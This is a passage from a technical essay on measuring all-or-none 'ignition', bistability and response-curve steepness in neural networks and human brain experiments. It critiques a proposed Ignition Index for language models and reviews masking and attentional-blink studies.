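The constant *c* sets the speed, tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β sets the strength of the feedback. With β = −1.5, the unit settles in the same state wherever it starts. With β = 1.5 and no input, it settles near 1 if it starts positive and near −1 if it starts negative. Solving the steady-state equation for β = 1.5, as for the one-unit model, gives two stable states whenever *x* is between −0.905 and 0.905.

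*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) deliberately built such units into networks. De Geeter and colleagues designed a type for parallel training, but Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* that it still performs worse on complex tasks than other recurrent networks that train in parallel.

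The table applies these arguments to five kinds of network. "Defined" means the question makes sense for the network as it normally runs. "With" introduces a manipulation the experimenter has to add first.

| Network | Bimodality | Self-sustaining activity | Hysteresis | Bistability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one forward pass | With noise, or with prompts that vary around one nominal strength | Undefined, as no output returns within the pass | Undefined, as nothing carries over between passes | Undefined, as each layer applies a different map |
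| Transformer generating text | Defined, if it draws its tokens at random | With the input made unreadable | With an input that changes during one run and earlier values made unreadable | With the readable context cut to a fixed length |
| State-space model | With noise or varied starting states | Defined, but activity always fades | Defined, but only as a lag | Defined, but there is always one stable state |
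| Depth-recurrent model | With noise or varied starting states | With the input withdrawn between iterations | With an input that changes between iterations while the state carries on | Defined |
| Classical recurrent network | With noise or varied starting states | Defined | Defined | Defined |

The row for state-space models applies only when the experimenter supplies every token. When such a model generates text, its output goes through a non-linear step and becomes its next input, so the argument for a single stable state no longer holds.

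Cutting a transformer's context to a fixed length makes bistability definable because it keeps the state from growing. If the model sees only the last 100 tokens and always picks the likeliest next one, it has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually enter a cycle. An experimenter can then test whether different openings lead to different cycles under the same instruction.

### Can depth or generation replace recurrence?

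Dehaene and Naccache conclude that transformers largely lack autonomous recurrent activity, but they note two possible qualifications. Layer depth could mimic how the workspace develops over time, and generation forms a loop that links present contents to past and future output.

The one-unit model illustrates how much depth can steepen a response curve. If the bistable unit with *w* = 6 and *I* = −3 advances in steps of τ, its activity follows *x*(*n* + 1) = σ(6*x*(*n*) − 3). Near the unstable state at 0.5, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1.5. Copying the unit into 20 successive layers, with its starting activity as the network's input, gives a memoryless function with a midpoint slope of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Only inputs within roughly a ten-thousandth of 0.5 give an output between 0.2 and 0.8, and nearly all the rest give one close to 0.071 or 0.929.

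Twenty layers can thus reproduce the amplification and divergence that make ignition look all-or-none, and even ten would give a slope of 58. But they don't reproduce what happens afterwards. A looped unit stays on for as long as its input remains in the right range, and its present state affects its response to the next input. The stacked version stops at layer 20 and carries no state into the next pass.

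This example copies the same weights into every layer, which ordinary transformers do not do. Dehaene and Naccache cite several authors who regard successive layers as equivalent to a recurrent network, but a measurement by Farid suggests caution. In idealised models of attention, the vectors at different positions come to point in the same direction as depth increases. GPT-2 with random weights did the same, with alignment, measured from 0 to 1, rising from 0.19 to 0.80 over its twelve blocks. In the trained model, alignment started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the long-run behaviour of an idealised map was evidently a poor guide to the trained network.

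Text generation offers a better example of a self-sustaining state. Language models sometimes fall into loops, repeating the same phrase. Farid treats escape from a loop like a particle's escape from a well. The height of the barrier is the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the best alternative. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, corresponds to physical temperature. With a gap of 5, the odds of choosing the alternative over the repeated token are about 1 to 148 at temperature 1 and about 1 to 22,000 at temperature 0.5.

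In twelve loops from GPT-2, the chance of escape at low temperature depended on the gap almost exactly as this account predicts. The gap also grew as a loop continued and then levelled off, so the loop strengthened itself at first. Farid tried three ways of breaking loops, such as raising the temperature when one began. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the trap being stored in the context, while these methods change only the randomness.

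A generating transformer can sustain a pattern through its own output, which a single pass cannot do. But the pattern exists in the text. No computation runs between one token and the next, and the cached vectors for earlier positions do not change. Dehaene and Naccache also point to models left to generate text from their own output, which deteriorates when researchers remove the contents of the J-space. This result suggests that the J-space is involved in the loop, but it doesn't show whether a J-space content sustains itself or the model derives it from the text again at each step.

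### The scale on which the state appears

One way to compute the state variable is probe accuracy, the share of inputs that a simple classifier labels correctly from the activations. Because it describes a whole set of inputs, it has no value for a single trial and cannot reveal bimodality across trials. It also cannot exceed 100%, so it flattens out even if the classes keep moving apart. Rahbar concedes that a probe finds what is linearly readable, which may not be what the model uses.

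Output probability and log-odds both have single-trial values, and they contain the same information. If *p* is the probability of one of two answers, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is also the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose the log-odds rise in a straight line from −10 to 10 as the input goes from 0 to 1. The probability then rises from 10% to 90% while the input increases by only 0.22, so someone who plotted only probability might report a sharp threshold even though the log-odds have no abrupt change.

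Bimodality depends on the scale in the same way. If the log-odds across trials follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, they have one peak, but the corresponding probabilities have two. About 29% of trials have probabilities below 0.1, 29% above 0.9, and only 4% between 0.45 and 0.55. For a normal distribution centred on 0, the second peak appears once the standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.41. Converting log-odds to probabilities can also hide the separation between two groups of trials. Groups centred on log-odds of 8 and 12 have probabilities of about 0.9997 and 0.999994, which look identical on most plots.

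The number of stable states, by contrast, does not depend on the scale. For the unit with *w* = 6 and *I* = −3, the steady states at 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929 become −2.57, 0 and 2.57 in log-odds. Any continuous one-to-one rescaling *y* = *g*(*x*) keeps different states distinct and turns each fixed point of *F* into a fixed point of the rescaled map *g*(*F*(*g*⁻¹(*y*))). Small disturbances that die away in *x* also die away in *y*. Hysteresis remains too, and the unit still switches on and off at the same two inputs, because rescaling the response does not change the input axis. The area between the two branches does change, so areas such as the 21.19 reported for the emotional agents mean little outside their own scale.

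This guarantee requires a one-to-one scale, and a single number computed from thousands of activations cannot be one-to-one. If such a number settles at two values under the same input, the network must have at least two settled states, but two states may also share one value. For example, Ugail and Howard's index includes an exponent *H*, which measures how long correlations last in the recording. They put *H* through a bell-shaped function that peaks at *H* = 0.7, so exponents of 0.6 and 0.8 both become 0.80, and a network that alternated between them would appear constant.

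Their other component, the variability of synchronisation between activations, averaged between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions. Dividing by the spread across trials helped turn such small differences into index values from −0.575 to 0.411. The published test of those differences is also unreliable. Its F statistic, the ratio of variation between conditions to variation within them, is 3.75, but the reported means and standard errors imply about 22.6.

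Position on a line between two reference activations avoids the squeeze of the probability scale. If *a* is the average activation for a clear case of one content and *b* for a clear case of the other, the position of an activation *x* is

λ = (*x* − *a*)·(*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

which is 0 at *a* and 1 at *b*. Equal movements along the line count equally wherever they occur. But a value of 0.5 could mean a real halfway state or an activation far off to one side, so an experimenter should report the distance from the line as well. Neither this scale nor log-odds is uniquely correct. For steepness and bimodality, the best safeguard is to fix the scale beforehand and check whether the result holds on another.

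### Four ways to weaken an input

Rahbar describes masking the input, adding noise to it and substituting random words, but reports results only for masking, which replaces random tokens with a blank. Masking can produce a positive result on a test for bimodality even when the network responds in proportion to its input. At a signal strength of 0.6, each token has a 60% chance of surviving. If the answer depends on one word, that word is present on 60% of trials and absent on the rest, so any network that uses it will produce two kinds of trial. If the evidence is spread evenly over 20 words, an average of 12 survive, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the distribution of that number across trials has a single peak.

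Adding noise to the embeddings, the input vectors for the tokens, varies the input continuously. The strongest noise in Rahbar's scheme has the same standard deviation as the embeddings themselves, but the original token remains identifiable in principle, because in vectors of 1,024 independent coordinates two random tokens lie about 45 noise standard deviations apart. A nominal signal strength of zero therefore does not mean that the signal is absent. The noise also differs on every trial, which blurs a sharp threshold in the average response.

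Mixing embeddings gives the experimenter exact control, because the same blend always produces the same input. A blend of two countries, as in the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, goes from one strong content to another without passing through a point where both are absent, so it tests competition between contents. Testing whether a content enters at all would require blending it with something neutral. In either case, the intermediate vectors match no token from the model's training, so an odd response to them might reflect their unfamiliarity.

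Varying image contrast comes closest to the brain experiments, and Dehaene and Naccache propose it for models that accept pictures. They would compare the J-space with earlier layers, whose activity should rise steadily with contrast. The comparison is essential because many networks rescale their vectors to a standard length, which can distort the response to contrast from the start. Suppose a full-contrast picture contributes a vector 20 times as long as a fixed background vector at right angles to it. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the picture's part has length 0.71 at 5% contrast and 0.97 at 20%. Later layers would show this early saturation even if they added no threshold of their own.

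The size of the changes also matters. Kanai points out that a derivative, which measures the response to an infinitesimal change, can miss a gate that opens only after a larger one. In its off state at *I* = −3, the bistable unit with *w* = 6 changes by only about 0.11 per unit of input. Tiny input changes there produce a weak, almost linear response, but raising the input by 0.42 switches the unit on.

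### When an input ends but stays readable

In an experiment with people, the input ends when the screen goes blank, but in a transformer, later positions can keep attending to a word after it appears. Dehaene and Naccache observe that attention can reach distant tokens as easily as recent ones.

"The input ends" can therefore mean several things. In the weakest sense, the word is no longer the newest token, but the model can still attend to it. An experimenter can also block attention to the word's position from some point onwards. Positions between the word and that point may already have copied its content into their own cached vectors, and retrieving a stored copy differs from sustaining an activity. The strictest option is to delete the word and recompute everything after it. Any remaining trace must then come from the surviving text, for instance because the model had already written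 the content down.

Recurrent networks allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can remove the input without resetting the state. De Geeter and colleagues trained small networks on sequences that began with 1 or −1 and continued with zeros. The networks had to output the first value at the end. The state of a linear recurrent unit faded during the zeros, while the bistable unit kept its value.

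But zero is also an input, and the result depends on that choice, just as it depended on the resting input in the one-unit model. With zero input, the tanh unit with β = 1.5 has two stable states, but an input of 1 after the stimulus would have sent it to the upper state regardless of the stimulus. In a language model, the text that fills the delay likewise affects the result, because a passage with a strong topic may displace content that would have persisted through a more neutral passage.

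## Measuring the response curve and reading its steepness

The response curve is the easiest of these measurements to make because it doesn't require the system to have memory. An experimenter presents the input at a series of strengths, starting afresh each time, and records each response. This works both on a brain and on a single forward pass of an artificial network.

### Grading the input and fitting the curve

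The experimenter first locates the threshold with a coarse sweep, then tests closely spaced inputs around it. These inputs must be close enough for at least two to fall on the slope. If the response is low at one input and high at the next, every curve above a certain steepness fits equally well. One intermediate value does not help much, because a very steep curve can pass through it if its midpoint shifts slightly.

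The usual curve to fit is a logistic function with adjustable ends:

*y* = *y*_min + (*y*_max − *y*_min)/(1 + e^(−β(*s* − *s*₀)))

Here *s* is the strength of the input, *s*₀ the midpoint and β the steepness. The response rises from 10% to 90% of its range as *s* increases by (ln 81)/β, or about 4.39/β. The experimenter should also fit a straight line, which represents a proportional response, and a step, which has no intermediate values. A logistic curve can closely approximate both, so the comparison has to penalise its extra flexibility or test all three on data left out of the fit. If the step and the logistic curve do equally well, the data cannot distinguish them.

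The width is more informative than β, because β can grow without limit while the width only approaches zero. The width also needs an error range. *Context effects on phoneme categorization in children with dyslexia* explains that when listeners sort syllables along a continuum from "ba" to "da" and hear each syllable only a few times, the assumptions built into the fit can strongly influence the estimated slope and ends of the curve. Someone who presses the wrong key on 5% of easy trials never gets above 95%, so a fit that forces the curve up to 100% will flatten the slope to accommodate those errors.

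Steepness also depends on the units of the input. Sergent and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect the physical unit of a stimulus, decibels in their case, to map linearly onto neural activity. Recording an early and a late stage of processing for the same inputs largely solves this problem. If the late response is steep even when plotted against the early one, the steepness arose between the two stages, not from the choice of units.

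### A masked digit and a late brain response

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, made this comparison between stages in twelve people. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of four letters around the same spot, which hides the digit if it comes soon enough. The mask appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility on a 21-point scale. Each person completed 592 trials: 128 at each of the two delays where the researchers expected mixed results, 64 at each of the other four, and 80 with the mask alone.

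The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with a dip at about 25%, so the researchers counted ratings above that point as "seen". The proportion of seen trials rose mostly between 33 and 66 milliseconds. Logistic curves fitted to each person's data gave an average threshold of 43.9 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10.5 across people. Accuracy on the number task had a similar threshold, 40.8 milliseconds.

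The researchers recorded the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp and subtracted the response to the mask alone. Two early components, beginning about 85 and 150 milliseconds after the digit, did not change significantly with the delay. Another component, beginning at about 180 milliseconds, grew quickly as the delay rose to 50 milliseconds and more slowly after that. Only the P3, a late positive wave, followed the same S-shaped curve as visibility. The responses to different delays began to follow this curve 270 to 300 milliseconds after the digit.

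To test for the S shape, Del Cul and colleagues took the rise between 33 and 66 milliseconds and subtracted the rises just before and just after it (16 to 33 and 66 to 83). The middle interval is about as long as the other two combined, so a straight line gives a score close to zero. A response that rises early and then levels off gives a negative score, and an S-shaped one gives a positive score. Only the P3's score was significantly above zero, and it was also significantly higher than the score of the component before it (p = 0.021). The direct comparison was needed because one result can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably. Still, the researchers had compared many components and the effects were weak, so they could not fully rule out a false positive.

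Without the intermediate delays, the component at 180 milliseconds would also have seemed to track visibility, since it was larger when people saw the digit. A second analysis, limited to trials with a delay of 50 milliseconds, supported the distinction. Only the P3 differed significantly between digits that people saw and digits they missed.

The experiment thus places the non-linearity late in processing, after stages that respond gradually or not at all to the delay. It does not measure how sharp the transition is, because the screen's refresh rate kept the delays almost 17 milliseconds apart. If the threshold were halfway between 33 and 50 milliseconds, a logistic curve with a width of 12 milliseconds would differ from a perfect step with the same upper and lower ends by at most 5 percentage points at those two delays. With 64 trials at a delay, the standard error of a proportion near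 one half is about 6 points. The test for an S shape also cannot distinguish a switch from a steep function with no memory.

### The Ignition Index

Rahbar adapted the idea to language models, testing nine ordinary transformers, two versions of Mamba and the depth-recurrent model Huginn-3.5B on seven tasks at six levels of masking. One task was to distinguish sentences with correct determiner-noun agreement from incorrect ones. For each combination of model, task and level, Rahbar fitted a logistic curve to probe accuracy at the last token, with the layer number in place of *s*. The Ignition Index is the β of that curve, and each model's score is the average index over tasks and levels.

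Ordinary transformers averaged 130.0 on the index and Mamba averaged 68.7. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention because attention resembles the broadcast in global workspace theory. Huginn scored higher along its iterations than along its layers, and Rahbar concludes that recurrence strengthens ignition if one measures along the right axis. The control with shuffled labels covered eleven of the models and reduced the index to zero in six.

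The index measures how accuracy changes across layers rather than across input strengths, so it can differ completely from the steepness of a response curve. Suppose layer 10 copies a word's content to the last position in exact proportion to the strength of the input, and no other layer changes it. The content then appears in a single step across the layers, even though the response plotted against input strength is a straight line. Attention can deliver information this way, so transformers' higher scores may reflect quick delivery rather than a threshold.

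Rahbar's data include probe accuracy at six signal strengths for each layer, so they could provide a response curve. But masking would make that curve hard to interpret. If the answer depends on a single word, and the probe is right 90% of the time when that word is left unmasked and 50% of the time when it is masked, then average accuracy at signal strength *s* is 50 + 40*s* percent, which is a straight line even if the network responds in an all-or-none way on every trial.

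### Widths smaller than one layer

The fitted transitions are also too narrow for the probes to detect, because the probes read only one value per layer. Rahbar defines 4.39/β as the number of layers over which accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range. This gives a width of 0.022 of a layer for Gemma 2 2B (β = 203.96) and 0.042 for GPT-2 Small (β = 104.72). If depth is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Rahbar does in some plots, the widths are 0.56 and 0.50 of a layer, still less than the one-layer spacing between measurements.

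At such scores, changing β hardly affects the fit. If the midpoint lies halfway between two layers, a β of 10 per layer already puts the curve's values at those layers within 0.7% of its upper and lower limits. A β of 300 puts them closer still, but probe accuracy is too noisy to show the difference. Rahbar capped β at 300, and 23% of the 504 fits reached the cap. If the cap had been 600 and the same fits had reached it, the average over all fits would have risen by about 69 without any change in the models. When Rahbar left out the capped fits, the averages fell to 77.2 for transformers and 36.4 for Mamba. The ratio between them grew slightly, so the cap did not create the gap, but it largely determined the size of the scores.

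Rahbar also publishes a width for most models, but these widths don't match the formula. The published width is 3.8 for Gemma 2 2B and 9.1 for GPT-2 Small. The mismatch may arise because the width implied by the average steepness can be very different from the average width. For example, two fits with β of 300 and 0.5 have an average β of about 150, which implies a width of 0.03 of a layer, but their average width is 4.4 layers.

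Something similar may explain the larger Mamba model's reported index of 78.9. Rahbar describes the model's accuracy as rising almost linearly through the layers. A straight rise over its 64 layers would have a width of about 51 layers and so an index of about 0.09, or 5.5 with depth rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Many of the highest values come from inputs with little or no signal. Several models, including Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 6.9B, scored highest at signal strengths between 0 and 0.4, and most capped fits occurred at 0.2 or below. Rahbar suggests that weak information either gets through at a single layer or fails entirely. A simpler explanation, which Rahbar also gives for many of the capped fits, is that the curves are meaningless when accuracy is near chance. If a logistic function is fitted to noise, one random jump between layers can look like an abrupt transition. Each model's score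 includes these values because it is an average over all signal strengths.

The comparison between transformers and Mamba is also weaker than it looks. The two Mamba models scored 78.9 and 111.5, so their pooled fits cannot average 68.7, which is below both. Averaging the individual models' scores gives 149.2 for transformers and 95.2 for Mamba, a gap of 57% rather than the reported 89%. The smallest transformer, Pythia 70M, scored 60.5, lower than either Mamba model, and GPT-2 Small scored lower than the smaller Mamba model. Transformers may well tend to score higher, but with only two Mamba models it is hard to tell how general the difference is.

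Before collecting data, Rahbar had stated four hypotheses, and most of them failed:

- Huginn would score highest. It scored below the transformer average, although Rahbar considers the prediction rescued by the result over iterations.
- Larger models within a family would score higher. GPT-2 and Pythia peaked at intermediate sizes, and the larger Gemma and Mamba models scored lower than the smaller ones.
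- Stronger signals would produce steeper curves. They did not do so consistently.
- During training, the index would jump when the model forms induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. In Pythia 410M it rose at step 256, long before they form at around step 2,000. Pythia 1.4B showed no significant change point.

Rahbar deserves credit for reporting the failed predictions, which do not by themselves discredit the measure. But the training results show a problem with its reliability. The index for Pythia 1.4B fell to nearly zero by step 4,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000, yet the main results give the same finished model a score of 175.7. The training analysis used only 200 sentences per task, so the score probably depends heavily on how much data the probes receive.

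The result over Huginn's iterations has the same limit of resolution. A β of 234.8 implies a width of 0.019 of an iteration, and on determiner-noun agreement the index was 299.9, almost at the cap. At most, this suggests that the answer becomes readable within about one pass through the block. That can also happen in a network with only one stable state, for example if each pass closes 90% of the remaining distance to that state. It is also unclear how different the two axes were, because Rahbar counted iterations as layers when measuring Huginn's depth.

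The shuffled labels do not address these objections. Rahbar compared them with the real labels only at full signal strength, but most of the capped fits occurred at weak signals. Shuffling also cannot test for a switch, because it removes the information altogether, so none is left to arrive gradually or abruptly. A more useful control would keep the information but remove the switch. For example, one could run the same fits on a network built to respond in proportion to its input. If that network also scored high, the index would not be measuring ignition.

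### Averages that flatten a switch

Averaging can also hide a switch, as it did for the toggle whose stiffness varied. In the masking experiment, thresholds had a standard deviation of 10.5 milliseconds across people. If every person had a perfect step at their own threshold, and the thresholds were normally distributed, the average curve would be smooth and take 27 milliseconds to rise from 10% to 90%. If each person's curve instead took 10 milliseconds to make that rise, the average would take about 29. These average curves are too similar to distinguish the two groups, so it matters that Del Cul and colleagues fitted each person's visibility curve separately.

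The slope of an average curve is the average of the individual slopes, so it cannot exceed the steepest of them. A steep average therefore means that at least some of the individual curves are steep, whereas a shallow average could come from shallow curves or from steep ones with different thresholds. Aligning the curves at their thresholds before averaging distinguishes these cases, but it can also make the average look too steep. If the experimenter places each threshold at the largest jump in noisy data, the aligned jumps produce a sharp rise in the average even when the underlying curves are shallow. Using half of the data to find each threshold and the other half to draw the curve avoids this.

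In people, the threshold also varies from trial to trial, and fitting each person separately does not remove that variation. On trials where people missed a digit masked after 50 milliseconds, the late response was still larger on average than the response to the mask alone. This average could reflect a weak response on every trial or a strong response on a few. An artificial network without added noise gives one exact curve for each prompt, but averaging over prompts can still make an abrupt switch look gradual. If thresholds along a blend of two words have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, the average curve will have a width of 0.26, even if the network switches abruptly on every prompt.

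In *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019) report support for graded experience that may depend on averaging. They gave 29 people faint cues, each made up of a light and a sound, followed by a buzz on one hand. They measured the cue's effect by dividing the reaction time after a correct cue by the reaction time after a misleading one, so a lower ratio meant a stronger effect. The ratio was 0.96 when people noticed neither part of the cue, 0.91 when they noticed one part and 0.86 when they noticed both. Noel and colleagues base their interpretation on the intermediate value, but an equal mixture of trials with ratios of 0.96 and 0.86 would also average 0.91.

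The networks that Noel and colleagues simulated raise a similar issue. They included the feedback that all-or-none theories require, and they also produced intermediate reaction times. Each plotted value averaged 100 trials with varying input. The simulated reaction time came from the area under a curve of activity over time, so an abrupt response that began later would cover less area and count as intermediate. Noel and colleagues may be right that experience is graded, but these averages don't show that any single response was graded.

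### Small gains that compound

A network can also look like a switch without containing one. If each of 20 layers multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 1.2, together they multiply it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If the final value is the log-odds of an answer, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over an input range of 0.11, compared with 4.39 without the amplification. No layer has a threshold, and no signal returns to an earlier layer.

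The Ignition Index would largely fail to reflect this steepness. The difference takes about 12 of the 20 layers to grow from 10% to 90% of its final size, which gives an index of roughly 0.4. So a network can respond very steeply to its input even though the response builds up gradually through its layers.

Goldbeter and Koshland's two tagging cycles in series steepened the response in the same way. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* gives the general rule that a cascade's sensitivity is the product of its layers' sensitivities. Sensitivity here is the percentage change in output for a 1% change in input. Three layers with a sensitivity of 2 each therefore give the cascade a sensitivity of 8.

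The product is correct only if each layer's sensitivity is evaluated at the input that layer receives. If one layer is saturated, its sensitivity is close to zero, which brings the product close to zero even when the other layers amplify strongly. The overall curve is therefore steep only over the range of inputs that keeps every layer responsive. This produces the typical S shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Feedback too weak to create a second state steepens a curve in a similar way, by sending the signal through the same unit repeatedly.

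Trained transformers have very steep response curves. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took the activations after the first layer for two different prompts, moved from one set to the other in small steps, and measured how much the model's output changed. The output barely changed over wide stretches, then changed a great deal within a narrow one. Models with random weights showed no such stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and with model size.

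The path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units in the network changed sign along the way. Most of those changes evidently had little effect on the output. The sharp boundary may come from many small effects adding up or compounding, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. It does show that ordinary training can produce flat regions with sharp boundaries in a forward pass, where no output feeds back and no state persists.

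### What a steep curve establishes

If enough of the tested inputs fall on its slope, a steep response curve shows that the system amplifies small differences between inputs in that range. If an earlier stage responds gradually to the same inputs, the amplification happens after that stage. This matters for ignition because such amplification is one of its defining features. The switch between countries that Gurnee and colleagues report is evidence of this kind, since they varied the input and compared early layers with later ones.

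The curve cannot show whether the system moved between two states or has one state that changes quickly with the input. Measuring at finer steps may reveal that an apparent jump is a smooth slope, which is worth checking in an artificial network because extra inputs are easy to test. But even a real jump would not prove that there are two stable states. Some language models contain many alternative sub-networks and send each token only to those with the highest scores. A tiny change in the input can alter which sub-networks run, so the output can jump even in a system that keeps no state.

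A gradual curve can be more decisive than a steep one. In the one-unit model with *w* = 6, the unit never settles at an activity between 0.211 and 0.789, because no level in that range is stable. Finding that a single noise-free case settles at every intermediate level as the input rises is therefore good evidence against a switch in the measured quantity, at least over the range tested. But the quantity has to describe one unit or one content, because a total over many small switches with different thresholds would also rise gradually.

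The curve has a practical use too, since it locates the threshold, where single trials can reveal what their average conceals.

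## Testing for two kinds of trial outcome at threshold

At its threshold, a system that switches between two states should respond strongly on some trials and hardly at all on others, whereas a system that responds in proportion to its input should give intermediate responses on most trials. Telling them apart requires many trials at the same nominal input strength, each measured separately. It also requires some variation between trials, because a system without noise would respond identically every time.

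### Collecting and comparing single trials

The experimenter finds the threshold input from the response curve and repeats it a hundred times or more. The same session should also include weaker inputs, stronger inputs and trials with no input, all in random order. These trials show what clear failures and clear successes look like, and whether the threshold has drifted. The experimenter should also choose the scale of the state variable beforehand, since rescaling can create or hide a second peak.

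The next step is to fit competing models to the trials. In a one-peak model, the responses at each input strength form a single bell curve, and its centre moves as the input gets stronger. In a mixture model, a share β of the trials comes from a high distribution and the rest from a low one. The low distribution stays where it was without any input, and a stronger input raises β.

A mixture of two distributions can have a single peak. If two normal distributions contribute equally and have the same standard deviation, their mixture has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture can also fit better than a single bell curve when there is only one kind of trial, because two overlapping bell curves can approximate one skewed curve. The comparison should therefore include skewed one-peak distributions and use trials left out of the fit.

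The spread of responses often reveals a mixture before the peaks do. If the two means are *d* apart and each distribution has standard deviation *s*, the variance of the mixture is

*s*² + β(1 − β)*d*²

The variance is largest at threshold, where β is one half. When *d* equals 2*s*, the distribution still has only one peak, but its standard deviation is 41% higher at threshold than far from it.

The two accounts can also be tested with inputs just below and just above the threshold. If the trials are a mixture of two outcomes, the low peak should shrink and the high peak should grow as the input rises. The low peak should stay in place, though the high peak may move. If the response is gradual, a single peak should slide from low to high.

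### Vowels in noise, with and without a task

Sergent and colleagues ran this test on 20 people who listened to two French vowels. Each vowel lasted 200 milliseconds and came at one of five strengths, from −13 to −5 decibels relative to a continuous background noise. Each session had 160 trials at each strength and 160 with noise alone. Everyone took part in two sessions on different days, and half of them did the sessions in the opposite order.

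In the active session, people identified the vowel and rated its audibility on an 11-point scale. Near threshold, at −9 and −7 decibels, the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale. The spread of ratings peaked near threshold in every participant. The instructions may have contributed to this pattern, because people were to choose zero if they heard nothing, the left half of the scale if they doubted there was a vowel, and the right half if they were certain.

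The brain recordings avoid that problem. For each person and each moment, Sergent and colleagues trained a classifier on signals from 64 scalp electrodes to tell the strongest vowel from noise alone. Their state variable was a trial's distance from the classifier's boundary, which has no upper or lower limit and so isn't squeezed at the ends as a probability is. Until about 200 milliseconds after the vowel began, the spread of this distance was flat or rose slightly with the vowel's strength. After that, the spread peaked near threshold. The average response had already been rising non-linearly before this peak appeared.

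They then compared three models in successive windows of 30 milliseconds:

- In the null model, the vowel has no effect.
- In the unimodal model, responses form one bell curve, whose centre follows an S-shaped function of the vowel's strength.
- In the bifurcation model, responses are a mixture. The low distribution stays at the level of noise alone, and the high one can grow with the vowel's strength.

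Sergent and colleagues fitted each model to four fifths of a person's trials and scored it on the remaining fifth. From these scores, they estimated the probability that each model was the most common one among people in general. In the active session, the unimodal model was the most probable for the first 250 milliseconds. The bifurcation model's probability then stayed above 95% for most of the period up to 700 milliseconds, after which the unimodal model was again the most probable until 900 milliseconds.

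The split also matched what people reported. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, the effect of the vowel's strength on brain activity depended on whether people had heard the vowel (p = 0.011), as one would expect if missed vowels leave activity at its baseline. Sergent and colleagues also used the bifurcation model, which they had fitted without using the reports, to assign each trial to the high or the low state. For vowels of intermediate strength, these assignments predicted whether people reported hearing the vowel, with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

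In the passive session, people heard the same sounds but had no task involving them. Between trials they did unrelated things, such as mental arithmetic. The late positive wave that Del Cul and colleagues had linked to visibility disappeared, so it probably reflects the task more than perception. But a different pattern of late activity remained until about 700 milliseconds, and its spread still peaked, now at −7 to −5 decibels. Sergent and colleagues attribute this shift to the lack of attention to the sounds.

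The experimenters asked people at random moments what was on their mind. People answered "the sound" 19% of the time, and the state assigned to the preceding brain activity predicted when they would give that answer. Seven more people who did only the passive session showed the same pattern, as did five who heard pure tones instead of vowels. These results make it hard to dismiss the split as a by-product of deciding what to report, although the window-by-window comparison of models comes from the active session.

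The location of the split is less certain. In both sessions, the estimated sources of the late activity included auditory cortex and other temporal, parietal and frontal areas. The supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, appeared among them only in the active session. But scalp recordings locate activity poorly, and Sergent and colleagues concede that the frontal activity during passive listening may have been spillover from the temporal lobes. If so, the split during passive listening was local and does not show the widely shared state that ignition requires.

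The choice of rival model also limits the result. The unimodal model adds its noise after the S-shaped function, and its standard deviation rises or falls linearly with its mean, so its spread cannot peak in the middle. The comparison therefore rules out a smooth response with noise added at the end, but it does not test a steep function with noisy input. The input in this experiment was noisy, because the background noise never repeated within a block and the same vowel came with different noise on every trial.

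### The dispute over the attentional blink

Psychologists have applied the same logic to what people report, often using the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images if it follows the first by a few tenths of a second. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, on a continuous scale. People's ratings were all-or-none. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

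Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) revisited this result in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*. According to *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, they found intermediate visibility for characters in the blink, and also for words, for which Sergent and Dehaene had found none. The same article lists intermediate ratings for masked shapes, moving dots and faint gratings. Sergent and Dehaene had themselves found such ratings for words that were masked rather than shown in the blink. The only contrary results the article lists are Sergent and Dehaene's blink experiment and the masked digits of Del Cul and colleagues. It adds that a model with only continuous variables describes visibility ratings adequately.

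Ratings depend partly on how people choose to use a scale, so other researchers asked people to reproduce a feature, such as a colour, and measured the error. They then fitted a mixture of two distributions to the errors. When people saw the target, their errors should cluster around zero, and the width of the cluster shows how precise the memory was. If they missed it, they had to guess, so their errors should spread evenly over all colours. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports that the delay between the targets changed how often people saw the second one but not how precisely they saw it, as we would expect if perception were all-or-none.

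*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* disputes this reading. It re-examines an experiment in which the second coloured square came one, two, four or eight places after the first. In a model where a population of noisy neurons encodes the colour, weakening the signal widens the cluster of errors only up to a limit. Any further weakening appears in the fit as extra guessing. The measured widths were already close to the limit at the longest delays, where the first target should barely interfere, so a gradual weakening of the signal would have looked like a rise in complete misses.

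Later experiments have mostly favoured gradual awareness, though not in every case:

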